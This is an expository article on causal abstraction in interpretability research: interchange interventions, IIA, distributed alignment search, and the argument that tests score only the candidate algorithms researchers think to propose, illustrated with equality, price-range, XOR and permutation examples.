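# Causal abstraction and the limits of testing only the algorithms researchers propose

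## How a proposed algorithm is compared with a neural network

Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple and a detailed description of the same system. It holds when the simple description correctly predicts the effects of changing part of the system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures neural networks follow internally, use this relation to test proposed algorithms. They write a small algorithm that would solve the network's task, alter an internal value while the network runs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Comparing answers alone would not show whether the network follows the algorithm, because many different procedures can give the same answers.

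A neural network computes in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, one for each unit (or neuron). A hidden state is the vector of activations in one layer, at one position, for one input. In a language model, each word or word fragment of the text has its own position, with a separate vector in each layer. A simple feed-forward network has only one position.

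Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in a sense already know every low-level causal fact about a deep learning model, because they can inspect the weights and activations that account for each output. Researchers still lack an explanation that a person can follow and some assurance that it is true of the network.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

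Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by expressing both as causal models. A causal model consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and then computing the other variables in order. A neural network already has this form because each activation is a variable, and its mechanism is the weighted sum and ReLU that produce it.

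A proposed algorithm can be very small, such as the seven-variable circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Four inputs, A1 to A4, take the value 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 is the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 = B2 and 0 otherwise. The circuit therefore computes (A1=A2)=(A3=A4), which is 1 when the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists call this the hierarchical equality task and have used versions of it since the 1980s to test whether chimpanzees and small children can reason about relations between relations.

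B1 and B2 are intermediate variables, quantities that the algorithm computes on the way from input to output. They make the circuit a candidate algorithm, a proposal about how some network solves the task. A lookup table of all sixteen inputs would give the same outputs without computing B1 or B2.

An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a fixed value. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If an intervention holds B1 at 0, C becomes 1, even though A1 and A2 still match.

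Researchers can't do exactly the same to a network, because they don't know in advance which numbers in a hidden state would mean "A1 and A2 differ", so they use numbers from another run. In an interchange intervention, which much of the literature calls activation patching, they run the network on a base input and replace one internal value with the value it takes on a second, source input. They make the matching change in the algorithm, for example by setting B1 to its value on the source input, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

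Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the candidate algorithm predicts. An IIA of 1 means that the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction after every swap in the test set. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy on the task.

Before any test, a researcher chooses a candidate algorithm, which determines the intermediate variables to look for. The researcher also chooses what kind of alignment map to use. An alignment map is an invertible function that converts a hidden state into new coordinates, some of which represent those variables.

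### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard pair their circuit with a neural network of thirteen variables: four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output Y. They set the weights by hand. With H for the first hidden layer and G for the second, the network is:

- H1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- H3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)
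- G1 = max(0, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and G2 = max(0, H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- G3 = H1 + H2 and G4 = H3 + H4
- Y = max(0, G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4)

The network's answer is 1 if Y is zero and 0 if Y is positive. H1 + H2 is the size of the difference between X1 and X2, and H3 + H4 is the size of the difference between X3 and X4. G1 + G2 measures how far those two differences are from each other. With inputs of 0 and 1 that alone would solve the task. The two subtracted terms are there for richer inputs, where both pairs may differ but by unequal amounts, and the answer should still be 1. (Even so, the answer is wrong when one difference is more than 199 times the other. With inputs of 0 and 1 this never happens.)

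The preprint prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a sign error. With plus signs, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives Y = 1.98 and therefore the answer 0, but the right answer is 1 because the values in each pair differ. The network would in effect check whether the values match in both pairs. Geiger builds a larger version of the same network in the programming notebook *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, with −0.999999 in these places. The formula for that larger network in Geiger and colleagues' theory paper also subtracts the two terms.

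B1 corresponds to units H1 and H2, and B2 to units H3 and H4. B1 counts as 1 when H1 and H2 are equal, which happens only when both are zero. One test uses (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, and copies H1 and H2 from the source run into the base run.

| Run | H1 to H4 | G1 to G4 | Y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
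| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with H1 and H2 from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs output 0, and the mixed run outputs 1. The swap cannot have worked by copying the source's answer, since that answer was 0. The algorithm also predicts 1 for C when B1 = 0 is taken from the source and B2 = 0 from the base.

There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, so there are 256 such swaps for B1. The network's output agrees with the algorithm's on all of them, so the IIA is 1. They agree because the later layers depend on H1 and H2 only through their sum, which is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it differs. In the notebook, Geiger ran 2,048 interchange examples on the larger hand-built network, swapping either variable or both, and the outputs agreed every time.

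Suppose a researcher instead assigns B1 to H1 alone and leaves out H2. H1 is 1 for the pair (1, 0), but it is 0 for (0, 1) as well as for the two matching pairs, so swapping it carries over only some of the differences. The network and the algorithm now agree in 176 of the 256 cases, an IIA of 69%, although neither has changed. A researcher who had tried only this assignment might well have reported that the network computes something close to "A1 equals A2", with exceptions, and might then have looked for a reason for the exceptions.

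The exact relation that the good assignment satisfies is constructive abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it by an equation that must hold for every input x and every intervention i on the assigned groups of units. In words, with τ for the translation from activations to the algorithm's values:

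τ(network run on x under i) = algorithm run on τ(x) under τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The abstraction is "constructive" because each variable of the algorithm has a separate group of units. To reduce the hand-built network's thirteen variables to the algorithm's seven, one drops the second hidden layer, merges H1 with H2 and H3 with H4, and then collapses the merged activations to 0 or 1. The spoiled assignment fails at the translation step because H1 = 0 would have to mean "match" for some inputs and "differ" for others.

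IIA measures how often this equation holds, using only activations that the network produces on some input. Researchers exclude other activations because they correspond to nothing in the algorithm, so there is no prediction to test.

### When the variables do not line up with units

Trained networks rarely look like the hand-built one. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that they found no direct constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own units, in a network trained on hierarchical equality. Connectionist researchers had already argued in the 1980s that training tends to spread one piece of information over many units and to use each unit for several pieces.

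The 2023 paper has a two-unit example that shows what goes wrong. The task is logical "and": output True if both inputs are 1. The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees and adds up the result:

- H1 = 0.94·X1 − 0.34·X2
- H2 = 0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2
- O = H1 + H2 − 1.8, with True if O is positive

The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable for each input, and the obvious guess is that H1 holds the first. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Their hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Copying H1 from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), so O = −0.26 and the network outputs False. The algorithm predicts True, because its first variable is now 1 and its second was already 1.

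Rotating both hidden states back by 20 degrees before the swap turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), so O = 0.08 and the output is True. The algorithm described the network correctly, and the earlier test failed because the researcher made the swap in the wrong axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the negative verdict spurious.

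With two units a person can see the angle. With sixteen, or several thousand, someone has to search for it.

### Distributed alignment search

The 2023 paper introduced a search method called distributed alignment search, or DAS. DAS learns the alignment map φ by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, while the network and the candidate algorithm stay fixed. Here h(x) denotes the hidden state on input x.

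1. The researcher fixes the candidate algorithm, the layer, and the number of coordinates for each intermediate variable. After φ has re-expressed the hidden state, the first block of coordinates belongs to the first variable, the next block to the second, and so on. Any coordinates left over belong to no variable.
2. The researcher draws a base input b and a source input s for each variable due for a swap. With two intermediate variables, the 2023 experiments sometimes swapped one of them and sometimes both, each from its own source.
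3. The algorithm, run on b with the chosen variables set to their values on the sources, gives the counterfactual output y*. This is the label for the example, and the network plays no part in producing it.
4. The network runs on b and on each s. The researcher applies φ to the hidden states, copies each chosen variable's block from its source into the base, and applies the inverse of φ. The result is a mixed hidden state, ĥ, from which the network carries on to its output.
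5. Gradient descent adjusts φ so that the network puts more probability on y*.
6. The researcher computes IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

The loss in step 5 is the cross-entropy, summed over all the sampled examples:

Loss(φ) = − Σ log p(y* | b, ĥ), where ĥ = φ⁻¹(φ(h(b)) with the chosen blocks taken from φ(h(s)))

Here p(y* | b, ĥ) is the probability that the network assigns to y* when it continues from the mixed hidden state. Training changes only φ. The network's weights (and so p and h), the algorithm (and so y*), the layer and the block sizes are fixed. IIA would make a poor training target because it changes only when an answer changes, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, as cross-entropy does.

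The loss contains no term for the values of the intermediate coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that DAS mostly ignores how hidden activations translate into the algorithm's intermediate values and relies on the output alone. A researcher who finds a map with low loss then takes this as sufficient evidence that the abstraction holds. If the algorithm has a variable for whether two objects are equal, training therefore tests whether swapping a block of coordinates has the same effect as swapping that variable, without checking that the block represents equality.

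The starting point of the search affects the result, so the 2023 team ran it with three random seeds and kept the best result. The size of the rotation can also be a problem. A full rotation of 512 activations has 512 × 512 entries, about 260,000, which is manageable. The team puts the number at 15.4 billion for BERT-base, a mid-sized language model from 2018, when the activations at every position of a text are joined into one vector. For large models, the team suggests learning only the directions that belong to the variables, which takes about 1,000 numbers for a two-dimensional variable among 512 activations.

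### What each kind of map assumes

The steps above don't specify what kind of function φ can be. Researchers choose the kind before seeing any score, and their choice is an assumption about how networks store information.

The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged, so a researcher who uses it can decide only which units belong to which variable, as in the hand-built network. The researcher is then assuming that single units, or separate groups of them, encode the variables. Sutter and colleagues call this assumption the privileged bases hypothesis.

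A rotation map, the kind used in standard DAS, is an orthogonal matrix that turns or mirrors the hidden state while preserving lengths and angles. (The 2023 paper calls these maps rotations, but the code also permits reflections. This doesn't change what the map can express.) Each variable now has a set of directions in the hidden state. These directions can involve all the units, but the directions for different variables must be at right angles. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode the variables they use in linear subspaces of their hidden states, meaning lines, planes or higher-dimensional flat sheets through the origin.

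An invertible linear map may also stretch and shear. The hypothesis about encoding is still linear, but the subspaces for different variables can now meet at any angle. The swap can also read a variable along one set of directions and write the new value along another, which is impossible under a rotation map. This gives the search considerably more room. *Parasite Features* (2026) uses an intermediate kind of map, "rotation+linear", which first rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to a few of the resulting coordinates (two in its case studies) and leaves the rest unchanged.

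Nonlinear invertible maps can also bend the space, so a variable can lie along a curve or a folded surface. Sutter and colleagues build theirs from reversible residual networks, which are neural networks in which every step can be reversed, and make them more powerful by adding layers or widening them. Using these maps assumes only that the information is somewhere in the hidden state in some form. This assumption is so weak that the maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. The 2023 paper mentioned nonlinear maps in an appendix, but suggested that they would be hard to find in practice and, given the linear connections inside networks, unlikely to be necessary.

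These families are nested. Picking out units is a special case of rotating (one relabels the axes), a rotation is a special linear map, and a linear map is a special invertible function. For a given network, algorithm and block size, moving to a wider family can therefore raise the best attainable IIA but cannot lower it. IIA figures from different families can be compared only with this in mind, and a published score means little if the family isn't reported.

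### The 2023 result on hierarchical equality

The first test of DAS used the equality task again, this time with a trained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues represented each object by a random vector instead of a 0 or 1, and trained a three-layer feed-forward network with ReLU units on 1.92 million examples. It reached 100% accuracy, including on objects that were not in the training data. They then proposed three candidate algorithms. The first computes both equalities, like the seven-variable circuit. The second computes only the equality of the left pair before the final step, which computes the rest. The third only stores the identity of the first object before the final step. All three solve the task perfectly, so a test of accuracy could not distinguish them.

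For each algorithm, the team made 640,000 interchange examples to train the rotation and 19,200 for testing. For comparison, they used two versions of the older approach, which assigns variables directly to units. One tried blocks of neighbouring units and kept the best. The other replaced the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole units. The table gives the highest IIA for each layer across all the hidden sizes and block sizes they tried.

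| Candidate algorithm | How the variables were located | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| | Blocks of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | Units nearest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Left equality only | DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| | Blocks of neighbouring units | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| | Units nearest to the rotation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
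| Identity of first object | DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| | Blocks of neighbouring units | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| | Units nearest to the rotation | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Guessing would score 0.5, since the two answers are equally common. For both equalities in layer 1, someone working unit by unit would have found 0.60, or at best 0.73, and could reasonably have concluded that the network does not compute the two equalities. With a rotation, the same network and algorithm agree perfectly. The learned rotations had turned most of the axes, so the two variables were spread over the layer.

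An exhaustive search with the old method would have been impractical, and it would still have tested only whole units. Testing 32 blocks took 31 seconds, but the team estimated that testing every way of choosing 16 units out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took about eight minutes.

A perfect score required assigning many coordinates to each variable. In the network with 16 units per layer, IIA was 0.88 with one coordinate per variable, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 with eight. With eight each, the two variables take up the entire hidden state, leaving no coordinates for anything else.

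The team also tested whether the subspace for left equality might actually encode the objects themselves, with later layers computing the equality from them. They froze the first rotation and trained another inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, so the network appears to have discarded the objects' identities and kept only whether they matched, as far as a rotation can detect.

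The drop after layer 1 is harder to interpret. The network may by then have merged the two equalities into the final answer, leaving no separate variable to swap, or the variables may still be there in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. In layer 3, DAS also scores lower than the blocks of units for left equality, at 0.50 compared with 0.57. Choosing units is a special case of rotating, so an ideal search over rotations with the same block size would have scored at least as high. Either the gap is noise or gradient descent missed a better map. A low DAS score can therefore result from a failed search as well as from the network itself.

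The 2023 figures are IIA on the training examples for the best of three seeds, so they are somewhat optimistic. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten seeds and scored it on held-out pairs. With rotation maps, they found the same pattern. The two equality algorithms lost much of their IIA by the third layer, and the identity algorithm stayed near 50% throughout. With a nonlinear map, the equality algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer.

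In the table, "Left equality only" reaches 0.99 in layer 1, practically the same as the algorithm with both equalities. The two results are consistent because deleting B2 from the fuller algorithm and letting the last step work from the objects directly gives the shorter one. But a team that had proposed only the shorter algorithm would have seen 0.99 and had no indication from that score of a second variable in the same layer.

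## Writing the candidate algorithms and what the list leaves out

A causal abstraction test starts from an algorithm that somebody has already written down. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that "no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test". The test scores only the proposed candidates, so it cannot find an algorithm that nobody proposed.

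### Where candidates come from

Researchers base most candidate algorithms on how people do the task. The circuit with two equalities follows psychologists' description of hierarchical equality. For addition, *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the method children learn at school, with a variable for the carried one. The carry is 1 on the base input 17 + 25 and 0 on the source input 30 + 47. Replacing the base input's carry with the source input's changes the algorithm's prediction from 42 to 32.

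The best IIA in any layer was 65% for the language model Llama-3.1 8B and 44% for the smaller Gemma-2 2B, counting only sums the models got right. Copying the whole hidden state gives 45% in Llama. Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported that a newly submitted method also peaked at 65% in Llama. Llama answers 96% of these sums correctly, so it has some way of adding. Either the school method only partly describes how Llama adds, or none of the searches found the carry.

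Candidate algorithms also come from earlier findings about networks. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. They took the position variable from the previous year's interpretability work. DAS located it with a best-layer IIA of at least 91% in each of three models. The candidate is limited, though, because it uses a lookup table from questions to positions and doesn't explain how the model works out the position.

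Language models now write candidate algorithms too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents propose a hypothesis about a network, then write and run code to test it, and are instructed to include at least one causal intervention in each experiment. This makes candidates easier to produce but may not make them much more varied, since language models learn largely from human descriptions of how to do things.

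All of these sources assume that somebody understands the task. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes choosing high-level variables as work for people with in-depth expert knowledge. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) argue that people can propose a logic for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but cannot list candidate algorithms for a system they do not fully understand, such as a network that predicts how proteins fold.

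That example needs qualifying. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, intervened on three protein-folding networks and did find variables with names. Biochemists know that opposite charges on facing strands can stabilise a hairpin, a shape in which the chain doubles back on itself, so the team looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates positively from negatively charged building blocks. They then pushed two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges along this direction, without changing the protein's sequence. In all three networks, some of the helices turned into hairpins. The effect was strongest in the early layers. In later layers, the networks represent something close to a map of distances.

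Researchers can propose individual variables for a task that nobody can solve by hand, provided scientists in the field have already named those variables. Lu and colleagues did not write an algorithm that predicts a protein's fold, and they had no reason to look for quantities that biochemists had not named.

### Why the search cannot return an unlisted algorithm

DAS keeps the candidate algorithm fixed throughout. Training adjusts only the map φ to fit the candidate's predictions y*. The researcher may repeat the run for other layers, positions and block sizes, so the search covers locations and maps but not algorithms. At the end, the researcher has a map and a score for the original candidate.

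For example, suppose someone swaps the connections of X2 and X3 in the hand-built equality network, so that it compares X1 with X3 and X2 with X4. The network still gives the right answer for all inputs of 0 and 1, because the answer is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even, however the inputs are paired. But H1 and H2 now hold the difference between X1 and X3. A researcher who doesn't know about the change proposes the old circuit, in which B1 means "A1 equals A2".

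If the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 0, 0, 0), B1 is 1 on the source and B2 is 0 on the base, so the old circuit predicts 0 and y* is 0. When H1 and H2 are copied from the source, the network combines the source's match between X1 and X3 with the base's match between X2 and X4 (both 1) and outputs 1. The loss counts this output as an error, so training on this example pushes φ away from the units that hold one of the network's variables.

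Swapping H1 and H2 gives the output that the old circuit predicts for 128 of the 256 pairs of base and source. In the second hidden layer, every possible map also gives 128, because the activations there depend only on the two crossed comparisons, which contain no information about whether A1 equals A2. The researcher sees 50%, the same as guessing, although the network runs an algorithm just as simple as the one proposed. If the list had included the crossed comparisons, the first layer would have given an IIA of 1 without any rotation, but the researcher could not have identified them from the 50% score.

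(The network that Geiger's team trained in 2023 could not have caused this particular confusion. Its objects were random vectors, and with those the different pairings give different answers.)

Researchers can revise a candidate algorithm after it scores poorly, but the revision again starts from someone's idea of the task, even with the systematic procedure in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026).

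### How long a full list would be

Four binary inputs have 16 combinations. A binary intermediate variable assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible variables and about 2.1 billion pairs of variables. Two of the variables are trivial because they are constant, and every variable is equivalent to the one with 0 and 1 exchanged. Most pairs also lose information that the answer depends on.

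Removing all of those, along with every pair in which one variable is the answer itself, leaves 22,179 pairs. Each gives an algorithm that solves the equality task perfectly by computing two yes-or-no quantities and combining them. Three of them are the three ways of pairing up the inputs. Most of the rest would look arbitrary to a person, with a variable that is 1 for, say, five input patterns that have nothing obvious in common.

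By comparison, Geiger's team tested three algorithms for equality in 2023, and Mueller and colleagues tested one for addition. A researcher can reasonably skip nearly all of the 22,179 as implausible, but doing so relies on a judgement about what networks are likely to learn, which the researcher makes before the test and without any support from the IIA. Once variables can take more than two values, or the inputs are prices or words, the list is practically endless.

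### Four candidates for a price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. As far as they knew, they were the first to use the methods on a large general-purpose language model, though Alpaca is small and old by current standards. The prompt gave a lower price, an upper price and then an amount, all between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. Alpaca had to answer "Yes" if the amount lay between the prices and "No" otherwise, and it got 85% right. The team had tried mathematics, logic and coding tasks on several models and had mostly struggled to find any that the models could do well.

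They wrote four candidates, each of which solves the task perfectly.

| Candidate | Variables to locate | How it reaches the answer | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | The last step also checks the upper price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | Yes if both are true | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
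| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the range | Yes if the amount is within half a range-width of it | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range, as a single variable | Yes if the amount is inside it | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues searched for the variables with Boundless DAS, an extension of DAS that learns both the rotation and the number of coordinates each variable needs. The researcher no longer has to choose that number, but each candidate algorithm is still fixed throughout its run. They trained on 20,000 examples at each of seven layers, tested on 1,000 new ones, and kept the best of three random seeds.

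Both boundary candidates did well and the other two did not, and several controls support this difference. At the layer and position where the two-boundary candidate scored 0.83, a random rotation scored 0.53. A rotation learned for the left boundary with the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on the range 2.51 to 5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. The two-boundary candidate's IIA fell only to 0.83 when the team put irrelevant sentences in front of the prompt, and by the same amount when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

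The team also ran the method on an untrained network of the same design. It scored up to 69%, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer, and the scores for these alignments dropped to 0% in the robustness checks. A score near 70% on this task is therefore weak evidence of anything.

The ranking is good evidence that boundary checks describe Alpaca better than a mid-point or a stored range does, at the positions Wu and colleagues tested. They searched from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and added the token just before the amount as a control where they expected to find nothing. But the price range comes before the amount, so Alpaca could compute a mid-point at those earlier tokens and use it later, and a swap at the later positions would not change it. This somewhat weakens the case against the two losing candidates.

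The left-boundary candidate scores 0.90 and the two-boundary candidate 0.86, but this difference doesn't show that Alpaca checks only one boundary. The left-boundary candidate is the two-boundary candidate with one variable deleted and that variable's computation moved into the last step, as in the equality task. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two-boundary candidate scores lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

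The ranking is mostly uninformative about algorithms that are not in the table. Suppose Alpaca computes how far the amount is above the lower price and how far it is below the upper price, and answers "Yes" if both numbers are positive. Swapping one of these distances always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the matching yes-or-no variable. The two algorithms therefore make identical predictions for every interchange intervention, so with the same map they must have the same IIA. They are compatible, since the yes-or-no version is a coarser description of the version with distances. But IIA cannot show whether Alpaca stores a single bit or a graded quantity at that point.

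Other unlisted algorithms do make different predictions. In one of the team's examples, the base has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50, and the source has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50. After a swap of the left-boundary variable, the predicted answer is "Yes". An unlisted algorithm could instead compute how far the amount is above the lower price and compare this distance with the width of the range. The swap would then bring in the source's distance of 6.00, which is greater than the base range's width of 5.00, so the prediction would be "No".

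The left-boundary candidate's success is some evidence against this algorithm at the location where that candidate succeeded, because swaps there did not behave as this algorithm predicts. The model could still compute the distance in another layer, as a step towards the boundary check. Wu and colleagues could have tested this algorithm with the same tool, but it has no score because it was not one of their four candidates. They acknowledge the general problem, describing themselves as "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves".

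### When several candidates pass

If only one algorithm could reach an IIA of 1 on a given network, an incomplete list would do little harm, because a researcher could stop at the first perfect score. Méloux and colleagues checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of two to five units, and one output for each logic gate they had to learn. One of the gates was XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true. For XOR, the team listed every formula built from "and", "or" and "not" up to a nesting depth of three. Counting formulas that differ only in order as one, there were 56. For each formula, the team tried every way of assigning its intermediate steps to groups of units and recorded the assignments with an IIA of 1.

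In one network with three units per hidden layer, four of the 56 formulas reached an IIA of 1, in twelve different places. All four compute XOR as "at least one, but not both". Two differ only in whether a variable stands for a statement or its negation, and the other two add a redundant step. The twelve matches differ mainly in location, since either of two units can serve as the "at least one" variable. None of the four formulas uses the other familiar method, "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In this network, the test therefore narrowed 56 formulas down to what is arguably one idea.

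In another small XOR network, the team tested only two hand-picked candidates and found 159 perfect assignments, with some for each candidate. Across their standard networks, which had three units per hidden layer and one gate to learn, an average of 2.7 algorithms reached an IIA of 1. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect assignments per network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, and training to a much lower error reduced it slightly.

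The networks are toy models, and nobody can run such an enumeration on a language model. But the result shows that two different algorithms can both have an IIA of 1, so a team that stops after one candidate gets a perfect score has learned nothing about the candidates it did not test. It is an open question whether large networks trained on rich data are compatible with fewer rival algorithms, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks they are has to show it.

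Something similar happened when three teams in turn studied a network with one hidden layer that learns to compose permutations. Given two ways of reordering five objects, the network outputs the single reordering with the same effect as doing both. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such a network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. They knew of no earlier literature containing this algorithm.

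In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a quite different conclusion. They argued that each hidden unit sorts permutations into families, for instance by which object ends up in a certain position, and that the network finds the answer by ruling families out. They supported this with causal interventions.

Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and that connects the two accounts. They also repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the account with families could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. They concluded that such interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one.

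### Is this just ordinary science?

A defender of the method can reply that scientists in every field think of an explanation, work out what it predicts and see whether the prediction fails, without first listing every possible explanation. Causal abstraction makes this test unusually strict, because the candidate algorithm has to predict the exact output for every swap, and another team can run the same candidate on new inputs.

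Much of this is right. Wrong candidates do fail. "Identity of first object" stayed near 50% in every layer of the equality network, the mid-point candidate did badly on Alpaca, and 52 of the 56 XOR formulas were not found in the small network. There is also some evidence that the measure tracks what it should. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compared many ways of scoring explanations on simulated systems whose correct high-level explanation is agreed. The results strongly supported causal abstraction, though only in certain variants, which differ in the distributions they use. But in those simulations somebody had already supplied the right explanation and built the map by hand, so the experiment tested whether a good candidate gets a good score, not whether the list contains a good candidate.

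The defence holds for some conclusions but not others, so the table separates three claims. Its last column applies them to the two-boundary candidate for Alpaca.

| Claim | What it requires | Two boundaries in Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is consistent with the network | A high IIA on new inputs, for a stated kind of map | Largely met, with an IIA of 0.86 |
| It beats its tested rivals | A higher IIA than each of them at the same layers and positions, with allowance for chance | Met against the mid-point and the stored range, but not against the left boundary alone |
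| It is the network's algorithm | A reason to exclude the untested rivals too | Not met |

Ordinary hypothesis testing can show that a candidate algorithm is consistent with the evidence and that it outperforms the rivals tested. Published summaries tend to go further and claim that the network uses that algorithm. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that Alpaca solves the problem "by implementing a causal model with two interpretable boolean variables". They are more careful in their discussion of limits, where they say that even an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

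Other sciences also have rival theories. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Physicists know about both versions and can say exactly how they are related, whereas a researcher who has tested one candidate algorithm doesn't know which rivals exist.

The easiest way to improve an analysis is to add candidates that solve the task in a way no person would choose, such as the crossed comparisons, and to report every candidate tried, including those that failed. Counting the swaps on which two candidates predict different outputs also helps, because only these swaps can distinguish them. The two pairings in the equality task differ on half of all swaps. In other tasks, candidates may differ on very few, and Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of source inputs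 can leave out the crucial cases.

### The preference for algorithms a person can read

A person can read nearly every candidate algorithm that researchers have tested. Wu and colleagues describe their four as "human-interpretable", and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) says that a causal abstraction from a network to a manifestly interpretable model can be a gold standard of interpretability. This preference for readable algorithms excludes almost all of the 22,179 two-variable algorithms for equality before any test.

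Researchers have good reasons to propose readable algorithms. An unreadable algorithm would be no easier to follow than the network's weights. A readable one can go into a report, where other people can find mistakes in it. People can also use it to predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, predictions based on the left-boundary candidate held for price ranges that the team had not used to train the rotation.

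Méloux and colleagues set out a pragmatic position in which an explanation may not need to be the only valid one if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. On this view, a researcher who finds several perfect fits can pick the most convenient.

The appeal to usefulness can also count against readable algorithms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers try to improve measurable proxies rather than understand or explain behaviour from a network's internals. If researchers only want control, they can use a direction that reliably changes the output without naming it or placing it in an algorithm. Someone who insists on a readable algorithm presumably wants to know what the network does, and convenience is a poor reason to choose one perfectly fitting algorithm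 over another for that purpose.

The more serious objection is that training rewards a network for correct outputs, but usually not for working in a way that people find natural. Mueller and colleagues note that the concepts a language model uses may not relate to those a person uses for the same task, and their carry variable may be an example. The matrix algorithm for permutations was new to the people who found it. Readability also depends on the reader. Specialists in group theory can follow an account in terms of matrices and families of permutations, but few other people can.

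People also tend to stop looking for candidates too early. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological work on people's desire for a single coherent explanation and a definite conclusion. A candidate that scores well and matches how the researcher would solve the task satisfies both desires. Choosing the simplest candidate doesn't solve this, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

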